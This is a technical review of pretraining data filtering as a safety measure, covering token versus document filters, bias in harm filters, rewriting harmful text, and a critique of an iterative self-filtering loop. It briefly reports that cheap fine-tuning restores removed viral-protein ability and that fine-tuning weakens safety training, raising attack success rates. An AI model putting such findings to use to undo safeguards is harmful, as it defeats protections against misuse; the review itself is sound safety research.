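Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical by their finer labels. If the flagged pages are of average length, a corpus of 100,000 tokens has 18,000 on flagged pages, and 9,000 of those are not medical. The whole corpus has at most 91,000 non-medical tokens, so the document filter discards at least 9.9% of the text the developer wanted to keep.

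The document classifier was accurate, with an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set of web pages. It removed the 9,000 tokens because they were on pages that really were about medicine. Even with a better classifier, keeping them would have required removing text in units smaller than a page.

Document filtering also lets more medical text through. About 77% of pages contained at least one medical token, so at least 59% of all pages passed the filter despite containing medical text. Many of these had only a stray medical word, but 37% of all pages were more than a tenth medical, about twice the share that the filter flagged.

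To compare the two methods fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many filtering thresholds, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less.

Filtering smaller units of text does not remove the overlap completely. A sentence that names the mutations that let a flu virus spread between mammals is useful and dangerous in the same words. A set of instructions can also be dangerous as a whole even if each step is harmless on its own. Rathi and Radford add that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, so a filter for knowledge will miss it. The slight drop in biology suggests either that some overlap remained at the token level or that the token classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.89, removed some biology by mistake.

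### Stricter thresholds

A stricter filter reduces capability more, as expected from the corrected count of false positives. In a second series of tests, which used loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters, filters that removed more tokens reduced medical ability more but also reduced performance on everything else.

Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can partly make up for this. A very strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much, but not all, of the text on nearby subjects. A large enough model can learn biology from what remains, but it has almost no medical text to learn from. In their tests, the stricter filters came closer to the best combination of low medical ability and high general ability as the models grew. They conclude that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets it to remove almost everything suspicious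 and trains a bigger model. The bigger model requires extra computation.

Filtering only the later part of training would mean screening less data, but Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### How the subject changes the cost

The overlap should be smallest where a subject has clear borders. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They sorted documents by source and category; for example, all their virology came from one archive of biomedical papers. Ordinary classifier errors therefore had little effect on the result. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed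 subjects and stayed small on the others. The removed text was also only a small addition, amounting to 1% of the general text in the main experiment, which used models of 800 million parameters.

Filtering achieves less when a subject shares most of its language with the rest of the corpus. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. A model that saw no stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through training. That is a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 30 for document filtering in medicine, although the models and data are too different for a close comparison. The model evidently learned most of what it needed from the other stories. On the remaining topics, the filtered models matched an unfiltered model 96% of the way through training,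 so filtering did little harm there.

Proteins can be separated even more cleanly than scientific papers because databases record which organism each one comes from. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering changed the prediction loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats. On viral proteins, the change was about 50 times as large, at 0.36 to 0.44 nats for the 650-million-parameter model. On one test of protein structure, the two largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered ones.

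The benefit was uneven, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the lost predictive ability in the largest model trained without viral proteins. On a different test, predicting how mutations change a protein, filtering had almost no effect for the influenza family. An average over the forget domain can therefore hide that a filter has done little about the specific danger a developer is worried about. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

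The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower kinds of behaviour. The experiments with the smallest measured costs all filtered domains of knowledge, and their results may not carry over to a filter for abusive or otherwise offensive text.

### Who loses from mistaken removals

Filters for offensive text have a further problem, because their removals fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. K cannot register this, since it counts all useful documents equally. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied several published filters to five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped these people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their terminology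 includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of each group's mentions that five harm filters removed:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
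| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

Under every filter, a group of women had the highest removal rate. Profanity-check, a classifier applied by the creators of the widely used Pile corpus, removed mentions of Western women at more than four times the rate for Western men. An average sample mentioned Western men nearly four times as often, yet the filter removed about 197 mentions of Western women and 179 of Western men.

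In Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, three of the five filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The Hatebase list affected post-colonial men more than Western women, and Perspective API treated three of the four groups alike. Their conclusion that the filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate is therefore slightly too strong.

Not all of these removals are mistakes. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to exclude those pages. The figures measure how unevenly the filters change the corpus. They are not false-positive rates, because the researchers did not check which of the removed sentences were harmless. The researchers also counted only named people, most of whom are Western men, and did not train any models on the filtered text.

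Some of the removals clearly come from crude rules. One of the five most common matches for the Hatebase list was the phrase "married to", and another was "slave", which any history of slavery would contain. Language models also make errors. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 while developing a safety filter. It gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. The article had joked that the sun is a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". The researchers found that Llama models often gave scores of 4 or 5 to text that human reviewers had scored 0, and chose a different model for the final filter.

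The choice of filter also determines what counts as harmful. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list concerned pornography, while those for Hatebase concerned race and sexuality. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained to select text resembling Wikipedia discarded 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the harm filters had flagged.

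### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting harmful documents might avoid some of the loss of capability that comes from deleting them. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 rewrite the ones that scored 1 to 3. The rewritten text keeps the facts but adds context and warnings. For instance, a caption to a photograph of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these into moral lessons.

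They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text. Each model then received the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which often weakens such training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the final model complied with:

| Training text | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
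| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The first two rows come close to isolating the effect of filtering. Removing every page with a score above 0 reduced the benchmark average by only 0.1 points, but it made the model less safe. The researchers' explanation matches Tan and colleagues' argument for keeping some unsafe text in training. The filter removed even mildly sensitive pages, so a less strict one might have done better. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

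The best-known result from Maini and colleagues, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from comparing ordinary training with a combination of filtering, rewriting, refusals, and special tags that mark unsafe text and help steer the model's output. Filtering alone increased the attack success rate, so the other steps must account for the improvement.

The effect of rewriting is also hard to isolate. The model in the third row was trained on the safe pages plus pages that a more capable model had rewritten. The lower attack success rate could come from the rescued content, the warnings, or simply more good-quality text. A fairer test would have added the same amount of generated text on harmless subjects.

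The benchmarks provide little evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge. On TriviaQA, the clearest test of factual recall in the set, the score fell from 34.6% to 33.0% when the researchers added the rewritten text. The average score is not very informative either, because several of the tests were too hard for models of this size. MMLU scores were between 27% and 29%, where guessing gives 25%, and no model solved more than 8% of the mathematics problems. A filter could remove a lot of useful text without changing such scores.

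Filtering made models safer in *Deep Ignorance* and less safe in *Safety Pretraining*. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the results differ because the filters removed different kinds of content. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them cannot reproduce it. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* also tested some of the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that they did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

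This explanation is still a hypothesis, since no experiment has applied both kinds of filter to the same model. If it is right, a constitution like Young's, which would cover both abuse and weapons, should treat them differently, because deleting text about weapons would make the model safer, but deleting abusive text could make it harder to train the model to behave well.

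## What each further round removes

A single filtering pass leaves some harmful text behind. Young's case for repeating it rests on a short calculation, Proposition 3 in the paper. If each round removes a share p of the harmful documents that remain, then a share (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful documents is left after n rounds. The safety gain is therefore

S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each round removes 80% of the remaining harmful documents (p = 0.8), one round leaves 20% of them, two leave 4% and five leave 0.032%. A weaker filter with p = 0.3 needs thirteen rounds to leave less than 1%.

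The algebra is correct, since it only multiplies the same fraction by itself, but it depends on p staying constant. In practice, this requires later filters to be better than the first, because they have to work on the documents that earlier ones got wrong. Young calls constant filter quality a weak assumption, presumably because it does not seem to require any improvement.

### Why the same filter twice removes nothing

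If a developer runs the first round's model again with the same threshold, the second pass removes nothing, because every document that scored at or above the threshold is already gone and the rest get the same scores as before. p therefore falls from 0.8 to zero, even though the filter hasn't changed.

A filter's quality normally means its recall on the original corpus, but in Proposition 3, p means its recall on the documents earlier rounds missed, which can be very different. Young's loop avoids the extreme case by training a new model each round, but the new model helps only if it catches documents the old one let through.

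Suppose the second model would also have caught 80% of the harmful documents in the original corpus. Let ρ be the correlation between its misses and the first model's. The share of harmful documents that both models miss is then (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing this by 1 − p, the share that the first model missed, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the removal rate in the second round:

p₂ = p(1 − ρ).

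If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and Proposition 3 holds. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and the second round removes nothing. At ρ = 0.5, the second round removes 40% of what remains.

The two models' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because both models apply the same constitution and share most of their training text. The second model has also learned from the harmful documents that the first one missed, as if they were ordinary text. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* notes a similar problem in self-training, where a model learns from its own labels and drifts towards ones that are confident but wrong. It also reports that two networks that choose training examples for each other eventually converge to the same model.

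### Easy documents go first

Proposition 3 can fail even if each round makes its mistakes independently, because some documents are harder to catch than others. The 10,000-document example has 800 purely harmful documents and 200 dual-use ones. If every round has a 95% chance of catching each purely harmful document and a 20% chance of catching each dual-use one, the first round removes 760 purely harmful documents and 40 dual-use ones, so p is again 0.8. But 160 of the 200 that remain are dual-use documents, which this filter rarely catches.

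| Round | Harmful documents left if p stays at 0.8 | Harmful documents left with mixed difficulty | Removal rate with mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 130 | 35% |
| 3 | 8 | 102.5 | 21% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 81.9 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 65.5 | 20% |

After five rounds, about 200 times as many harmful documents remain as Proposition 3 predicts. (The fractions are averages.) The filter catches 20% of dual-use documents in the first round, and to keep p at 0.8 in the second, it would have to catch 76% of those that remain.

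If filters do not improve, repeated rounds never remove more than a constant removal rate would predict. When each document has its own fixed chance of removal in every round, and these chances average p at the start, the share left after n rounds is at least (1 − p)ⁿ. Documents with no chance of removal, perhaps because they are in a language the filtering model handles poorly, stay in the corpus permanently.

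The mixed case also fits Young's expectation that the filter removes dual-use text last. From the third round on, more than 90% of the harmful documents the filter removes in this example are also useful.

### Young's reply on diminishing returns

Young expects diminishing returns but argues that the later rounds still add up. If the first round removes 80% of the harmful documents and the second removes only 50% of the rest, the two together remove 90%. The arithmetic is correct, and the 50% assumed for the second round is not very demanding. By the formula above, two filters that each remove 80% on their own would together remove 90% if their misses had a correlation of 0.375.

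But this is a weaker claim than Proposition 3, since repeated filtering need not approach complete removal if each round removes a smaller share of the remaining harmful documents than the last. If the rounds removed 80%, 40%, 20% and so on, halving each time, the share of the original harmful documents left would never fall below about 7.8%.

A proof of exponential decay does exist for a related procedure. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, study the repeated correction of large datasets, such as the records of the Swedish parliament. Someone proposes a batch of edits, a person checks a random sample of them, and the batch goes in only if enough of the sample is correct. Under their assumptions, the chance that the dataset is free of errors approaches 1. On average, each accepted batch multiplies the number of errors by

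μ = 1 − 2λ(½ − r),

where λ is the average size of a batch as a share of the remaining errors and r is the average share of its edits that are wrong. If λ is 0.8 and r is 0.1, then μ is 0.36, so 64% of the errors disappear. With no wrong edits, μ is 1 − λ, which is Young's formula with λ in place of p.

The proof draws λ from the same distribution in every round, no matter how few errors remain or how hard they are to find. It therefore assumes a steady removal rate, as Young does, but does not explain what would produce one.

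Yrjänäinen and colleagues allow for bad edits, but their procedure has protections that Young's loop lacks. A person outside the loop can reject a poor batch, and a later batch can undo a wrong edit. The proof also assumes that batches get smaller as errors become rarer, but a filter's false positives come from the harmless documents, which are nearly as numerous in the fifth round as in the first.

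### The price of each round

The 10,000-document example starts with 7,800 useful, harmless documents. Suppose Proposition 3 holds with p = 0.8, and each round also mistakenly removes 1% of the useful, harmless documents that remain, so q = 0.01.

| Round | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents left | Useful, harmless documents removed | Useful, harmless documents lost per harmful one removed |
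|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 78.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 77.2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 76.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 75.7 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 74.9 | 58.5 |

Five rounds remove 99.968% of the harmful documents, along with about 382 useful, harmless ones. Each round removes almost as many useful documents as the one before, but only a fifth as many harmful ones. The number of useful documents lost per harmful document removed therefore rises by a factor of (1 − q)/(1 − p), or 4.95, with each round. Here p is the share of harmful documents a round catches, and q is its false-positive rate. For the fifth round to lose as few useful documents per harmful one as the first, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 60,000.

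These figures leave out the dual-use documents. If the filter removes those at the same 80% rate, the corpus loses 3.0% of its useful documents after one round and 7.3% after five. In a corpus of a billion documents with the same mix, the fifth round would remove 128,000 harmful documents and 7.5 million useful, harmless ones.

Whether a further round is worthwhile depends on how harmful the removed documents are. A developer willing to lose up to ten useful documents for each harmful one removed would stop after the third round. Losing ten seems too many to remove a page of insults, but losing 58 might be justified to remove instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

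Some evidence also suggests that the last remaining errors matter most. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their medical token classifier before filtering. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were mostly right, but further errors made little difference once the labels were poor. Because the flips went in both directions, the result does not isolate the effect of missed medical text, but it suggests that judging a late round by counting the documents it removes could understate its value.

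The constant false-positive rate is also an assumption. An unchanged scorer flags no new documents on a second pass, harmful or harmless, so q could fall along with p. The two will probably move together, because a model that differs enough from its predecessor to find new harmful documents will also misjudge some new harmless ones. Even if q and p fell in proportion, the number of useful documents lost for each harmful one removed would keep rising as long as harmful documents ran out faster than useful ones.

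A developer could limit the damage by using the sampling check from Yrjänäinen and colleagues. For large samples, their best rule accepts a batch when slightly more than half of the sampled edits are correct. In the example, harmful documents make up 90% of those removed in the first round, 64% in the second, and 27% in the third. The removed documents include some of the 1,200 that are neither harmful nor useful. The rule would stop the process after two rounds, with 40 harmful documents left and 155 useful, harmless ones lost. A person could tell these rounds apart by reading a few hundred discarded documents.

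Another option is to recheck flagged documents and restore those judged harmless, as the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* did for documents flagged by the word list. Adding this check at the end of each round would lower q, but it would also let some harmful documents back in.

### A fair comparison

A second round may find more harmful documents because more text has been removed overall, not because of the retraining. A developer could also remove more text in a single pass by lowering the filter's threshold, so comparing the two methods is fair only if both remove the same amount of data.

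In the earlier example of a million documents, the filter caught 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents at the 0.8 threshold and also discarded 12,000 harmless ones. Suppose a second round catches half of the remaining harmful documents, as in Young's reply, with the same false-positive rate. The two rounds together discard about 32,900 documents, of which 9,000 are harmful.

A single stricter pass could also discard 32,900 documents. The example gives results for discarding 20,000 and 60,000 documents, and a normal classifier finds proportionally fewer harmful documents as its threshold falls, so the stricter pass would catch between about 8,480 and 9,500 harmful documents. The second round might catch around 500 more than that pass, or around 500 fewer while also needing an extra training run.

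A further control would test whether retraining classifiers on filtered text makes any difference. The developer would train several classifiers on the original corpus from different random starting points, discard any document that at least one of them flags, and adjust the thresholds so that the total removed matches the loop's. If this works as well as the loop, the loop's benefit came from using more than one classifier, and the developer could train them all at the same time.

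Rathi and Radford used this kind of matching to compare six token classifiers. They set each threshold so that exactly 20% of the tokens counted as medical, then trained language models on the rest. Models trained on data filtered by the more accurate classifiers had less medical ability for the same general ability. Since every filter removed the same number of tokens, the difference must have come from which tokens they removed.

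Measuring p in late rounds is harder because few harmful documents remain. The developer would need a set of harmful documents labelled by people before the first round, and would then count how many survive each round. If p is 0.8, only 0.16% of them reach the fifth round, so the developer would need 62,500 labelled documents at the start to have 100 left to test by then.

A filter cannot count the unsafe items it missed. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a training set with "0% unsafe images" has 0% only according to the program that labelled it. In the study, models trained on such a set still produced unsafe images. Changing the safety filter did not eliminate these outputs, so missed images may not be the main cause.

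### Recognising harm after filtering

Experiments on toxic language are evidence against Young's expectation that a model trained on cleaner text will catch subtler harm. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed web pages that a toxicity classifier scored above various thresholds, keeping between 98% and 61% of the data. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the filtered datasets and fine-tuned each one to recognise offensive text. Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. On every test set, the model that best recognised toxic text had been trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed.

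This loss persisted even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples, which a model that works from a written constitution might not have. The size of the effect is less worrying. In a related test, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from another corpus. Removing one of the most toxic sources, a collection of web pages that made up 6.9% of the data, lowered recognition scores by about 1.5%.

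Stricter filters also left the models with less text of every kind, which could explain part of the drop. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text fixed and adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, in amounts up to 25% of the corpus. Models of about a billion parameters got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share rose.

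Li and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to the internal activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. The probes' average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 points higher in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the one trained on none. That gain is small, but the model trained on toxic text also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

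They think this happens because a model with limited internal space stores rare concepts on top of unrelated ones. They tested the idea on a tiny network trained on artificial sequences. When one group of sequences was rare, the network's internal representation of it overlapped heavily with those of other groups, and the overlap shrank as the group became more common. If the same happens to harmful text in a filtered corpus, later models could confuse it with harmless text more often, which would both lower p and raise q.

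Neither study shows how quickly recognition fades once harmful text is scarce. Li and colleagues call their 25% share exaggerated, and chose it to make sure their range included the best amount. A second round of filtering might cut harmful text from 2% of the corpus to 0.4%, and that change could have a much smaller effect.

The results for medicine are more favourable to Young. Rathi and Radford used probes to test whether their filtered models could tell medical tokens from others. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford suggest the models were separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. Drug names are unfamiliar to a model trained on almost no medical text, but the words in an insult also appear in other settings in any model's training data.

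In later rounds, a developer could look for leftover technical text by comparing two models' predictions, as Chen and colleagues did. Documents that the unfiltered model predicts much better than the filtered one probably resemble what the first round removed. But unfamiliarity is a poor sign that a document is dangerous, because harmless text on a rare subject is unfamiliar too.

Later rounds would often have to make finer distinctions, such as between dangerous and ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford tested whether probes could make a similar distinction, between neurology papers and papers on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model, but not on models trained with document filtering.

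Young's loop removes whole documents, so the better result, which came from document filtering, is the more relevant one. That result may not hold over several rounds, because the filter left some medical text in most of the documents it kept, and the models had therefore still seen a fair amount of medicine. The test also covered only the smallest models, and its probes were trained on labelled examples.

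Rathi and Radford took the opposite approach to Young's and gave one version of their filter more exposure to the subject it had to detect, by pretraining it on a corpus that was half biomedical papers. Its F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The extra exposure made no clear difference, which suggests that a modest loss of exposure might not matter much either.

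### Learning from a weaker filter

For the loop to improve, each model has to classify documents more accurately than the one that selected its training text. In a related test, Rathi and Radford used labels from a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, to train a stronger one, built on a 224-million-parameter model. They then checked whether the stronger classifier could overcome the mistakes in those labels.

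A stronger classifier trained on a weaker one's labels could outperform it when the labels applied to tokens, but was consistently worse when they applied to whole documents. This is a bad sign for a loop that filters documents, though the match is not exact, because a new model in Young's loop would not train on its predecessor's labels.

In their main experiments, Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. They note that such labeling models become harder to find as the trained models grow, and ask whether a model could start from a few weak labels and do without a strong classifier. They leave this question open, but the approach is close to what Young proposes.

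### Self-filtering, round by round

No published experiment appears to have run Young's loop for safety and counted what each round caught. The nearest evidence comes from filtering for quality. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* kept training one model as the data changed in its main experiment, but it also trained four models from scratch, one after another.

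The first model learned from all 11.49 million pairs of images and captions. It then scored every pair by how well the caption matched the image, and the second model trained on the top 30%. The second model chose the data for the third in the same way, and the third for the fourth. Each model saw 12.8 million examples, including repeats. The scores are averages over 38 tasks:

| Model | What chose its data | Average score | Gain over the previous round |
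|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Nothing, all pairs used | 13.5 | |
| Round 2 | Round 1 model | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 model | 15.4 | 0.8 |
| Round 4 | Round 3 model | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 | |
| Comparison, trained four times as long | Nothing, all pairs used | 18.4 | |

The second, third and fourth models all trained on the same amount of selected data, so the rise from 14.6 to 15.6 must come from better choices rather than stricter filtering. Scores varied by 0.3 or 0.4 between random starting points, so the last gain could be noise, but the first two are probably real. By the fourth round, the selection was almost as good as one made by CLIP, a much stronger model.

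This is the best evidence that a model trained on data it selected can then select better data. The result may not apply to harmful text, because here the models were trained on the same task they performed as filters. They learned to match images with captions, and filtering meant finding pairs that matched badly, so training on cleaner pairs also trained them to filter. A safety filter, however, has to recognise harmful text, and cleaner data contains fewer examples of it to learn from.

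Each model in the experiment also selected from the full collection, so a good pair that the first model wrongly rejected could return in a later round. Young's loop could recover good documents in the same way if each model rescored the original corpus, but harmful documents could then return too.

The rounds used computation inefficiently. A single model trained four times as long saw as many examples as the four models combined, and it scored 18.4. The researchers conclude that starting from scratch each time is wasteful. The comparison is less decisive for safety, since longer training on unfiltered text would not remove dangerous knowledge. But a developer could also spend the computation on a better classifier for a single filtering pass.

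### How OpenAI improved the DALL·E 2 filters

Later rounds can also be useful when they improve the classifiers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data. OpenAI first trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then improved the classifiers over repeated rounds of human labelling.

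To reduce false positives, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every bad image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. This could not reveal the bad images the classifier missed. To find those, the company trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known bad images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them.

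The later classifiers therefore improved because people supplied new information about the earlier ones' mistakes. OpenAI did not retrain the image generator between rounds, and it filtered the whole dataset only once the classifiers were ready. The method addresses correlated misses by looking for the kinds of image that the classifier tends to overlook. Adding it to Young's loop would make a steady removal rate more plausible, but people would then have to label images in every round.

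The final filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules. It also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. A model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men when asked for a picture of a chief executive. OpenAI corrected most of this imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had removed too often.

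Five rounds of filtering at those rates would make "woman" 53% less frequent and "man" 27% less frequent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the early rounds would remove the most easily misjudged images. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI instead made its filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

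## Where repeated filtering stops

A corpus is finite and the loop never adds anything to it, so repeated filtering must eventually stop removing documents. Young states in Theorem 1 that the loop reaches a fixed point, a corpus that further rounds leave unchanged, in at most |D| rounds, where |D| is the number of documents in the original corpus. The theorem holds regardless of the filter's quality, so it cannot be used to infer what the final corpus contains.

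### The proof

Each round keeps some or all of the documents it receives, so each corpus is a subset of the previous one. A round that changes the corpus removes at least one document, so at most |D| rounds can change it. If the same corpus always produces the same model, a round that removes nothing ends the process, because the next model will be identical and will also remove nothing.

The limit of |D| rounds is too high to help with planning, since it allows ten billion training runs for a corpus of ten billion documents. In practice, the stopping point depends on how the developer sets the threshold. Young uses a fixed score, so a round can find nothing to remove. A rule that removes a set share of the highest-scoring text, as Glarou and Jaggi's did, would remove something every round, and ten rounds at 20% would leave about 11% of the corpus.

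A fixed score could have a similar effect if the same score means different things for different models. Young expects a model trained on clean text to notice harmful documents because they look unlike its training data. A model that judges this way could keep flagging milder and milder text after the harmful documents are gone, because some document is always the most unusual one left.

### Self-consistent corpora

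Young calls a corpus self-consistent if a model trained on it scores every document in it below the threshold. If training is deterministic, the corpus where the loop stops is always self-consistent, because the last model was trained on that corpus and flagged nothing in it.

The empty corpus also fits, since it has no documents to flag. A filter satisfies Theorem 1 if it rejects everything in the first round or if it accepts everything.

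The loop can also stop while harmful text remains. In experiments on toxic language, models trained on more strictly filtered text were worse at recognising such language. As a crude illustration, suppose that a model recognises harm only if its corpus contains at least 50 harmful documents, and that the original corpus contains 100. A filter that removes 60% of them leaves 40, and the next model removes none of them. A filter that removes 45% leaves 55, which is enough for another round, so the loop stops with about 30 and the weaker filter produces the cleaner corpus. Young acknowledges that a loss of recognition could make the process "stall or drift".

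### Random variation in training

Real training involves random choices, such as the model's initial parameters. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), a study of toxicity classifiers, points out that changing the random seed changes the trained model and that competing models can give the same text conflicting labels.

The process may therefore continue after a round that removes nothing. Suppose ten remaining documents each have an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold in any round. A round would have about a 60% chance of removing none of them, and the next round would still have about a 40% chance of removing at least one. Theorem 1's limit on the number of rounds also fails in this case. At most |D| rounds can remove something, but any number of rounds that remove nothing can occur between them.

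If each round makes its random choices independently, the corpus stops changing for good only when no possible training run would remove anything from it. If every document has a one-in-a-million chance of removal per round, only an empty corpus meets that condition. Emptying the corpus would take millions of rounds, so the loss itself is not a practical concern. But at that rate, a corpus of ten billion documents would lose about 10,000 per round, and a developer waiting for a round that removes nothing would in practice never stop. A more workable rule would be to train two models on the same corpus, count the documents on which they disagree, and stop once a round removes no more than that number.

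### The largest self-consistent corpus

Young describes the fixed point as "the largest self-consistent corpus reachable from D" but does not prove this. If "reachable" refers only to the corpus where the loop stops, the description adds nothing. If it refers to every self-consistent corpus inside D, the claim is false in general, as a small example shows.

Suppose D contains 600 documents in formal English and 400 in a dialect, all harmless. The model learns what normal writing looks like from its corpus, and it flags any kind of writing that makes up less than 45% of it. Dialect makes up 40%, so the first round deletes all of it and the loop stops at 600 formal documents. But a corpus of 488 formal and 400 dialect documents is also self-consistent, because dialect makes up just over 45% of it, and this corpus is larger, with 888 documents.

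Under the same rule, different starting corpora lead to different end states:

| Starting corpus | Share of dialect | Final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 600 formal, 400 dialect | 40% | 600 formal |
| 400 formal, 600 dialect | 60% | 600 dialect |
| 450 formal, 400 dialect | 47% | 450 formal, 400 dialect |

The last corpus starts with 150 fewer documents than the first and ends with 250 more. If a developer had removed some formal duplicates before starting, the dialect would have stayed in the corpus. Chance can also change the final corpus. One random seed could produce a model with a cut-off of 45%, and another a model with a cut-off of 38%. Two developers who each kept one of these seeds throughout would start from the same 1,000 documents and constitution, but one would finish with 600 documents and the other with all 1,000. Young leaves open whether the fixed point is unique, but without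 further assumptions it is not.

The claim would be true if adding documents to a model's training corpus never made the model reject a document it would otherwise have accepted. A model trained on any self-consistent corpus E inside D accepts all of E. Under this assumption, a model trained on D does too, so the first round keeps all of E. The same argument applies to every later round, so the final corpus contains every self-consistent corpus inside D and is therefore the largest.

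This assumption fits Young's hope that models trained on smaller, cleaner corpora will judge more strictly. The toxicity experiments suggest instead that a model trained on a less filtered corpus would reject more. Even where the claim holds, the largest self-consistent corpus is not necessarily good for safety, because it also keeps the most harmful text.

### Why approval says little about the constitution

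The loop runs until the model classifies every document in its corpus as acceptable, whatever the constitution contains. If the constitution classed all criticism of a government as harmful, a successful run would leave no such criticism in the corpus. Young accepts this limit and writes that the analysis guarantees "self-consistency, not alignment with human values".

Even a good constitution would not determine where repeated filtering stops, because each new model may interpret the same words differently. Young describes a document that scores 0.4 under the first model and 0.6 under the second, and suggests studying such cases to see how training data affects interpretation. If small changes in the data cause large changes in the verdicts, the constitution may be too vague. Random seeds also change verdicts, so a developer would need to train several models on each corpus to distinguish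 a real shift in interpretation from chance.

Iterative correction can give a stronger guarantee when someone outside the loop judges the results. Yrjänäinen and colleagues define an error as a difference between the stored data and a true version that a person can check, such as the printed record of a parliamentary speech. Their procedure therefore converges to correct data, whereas Young's converges only to data that the model accepts. Raising the acceptance threshold from 60 correct edits in 100 to 67 preserves the guarantee even if there is a 10% chance that the checker passes an edit without properly judging it. Harmfulness has no printed original to compare against, so a developer would have to use human reviewers' judgement as the standard.

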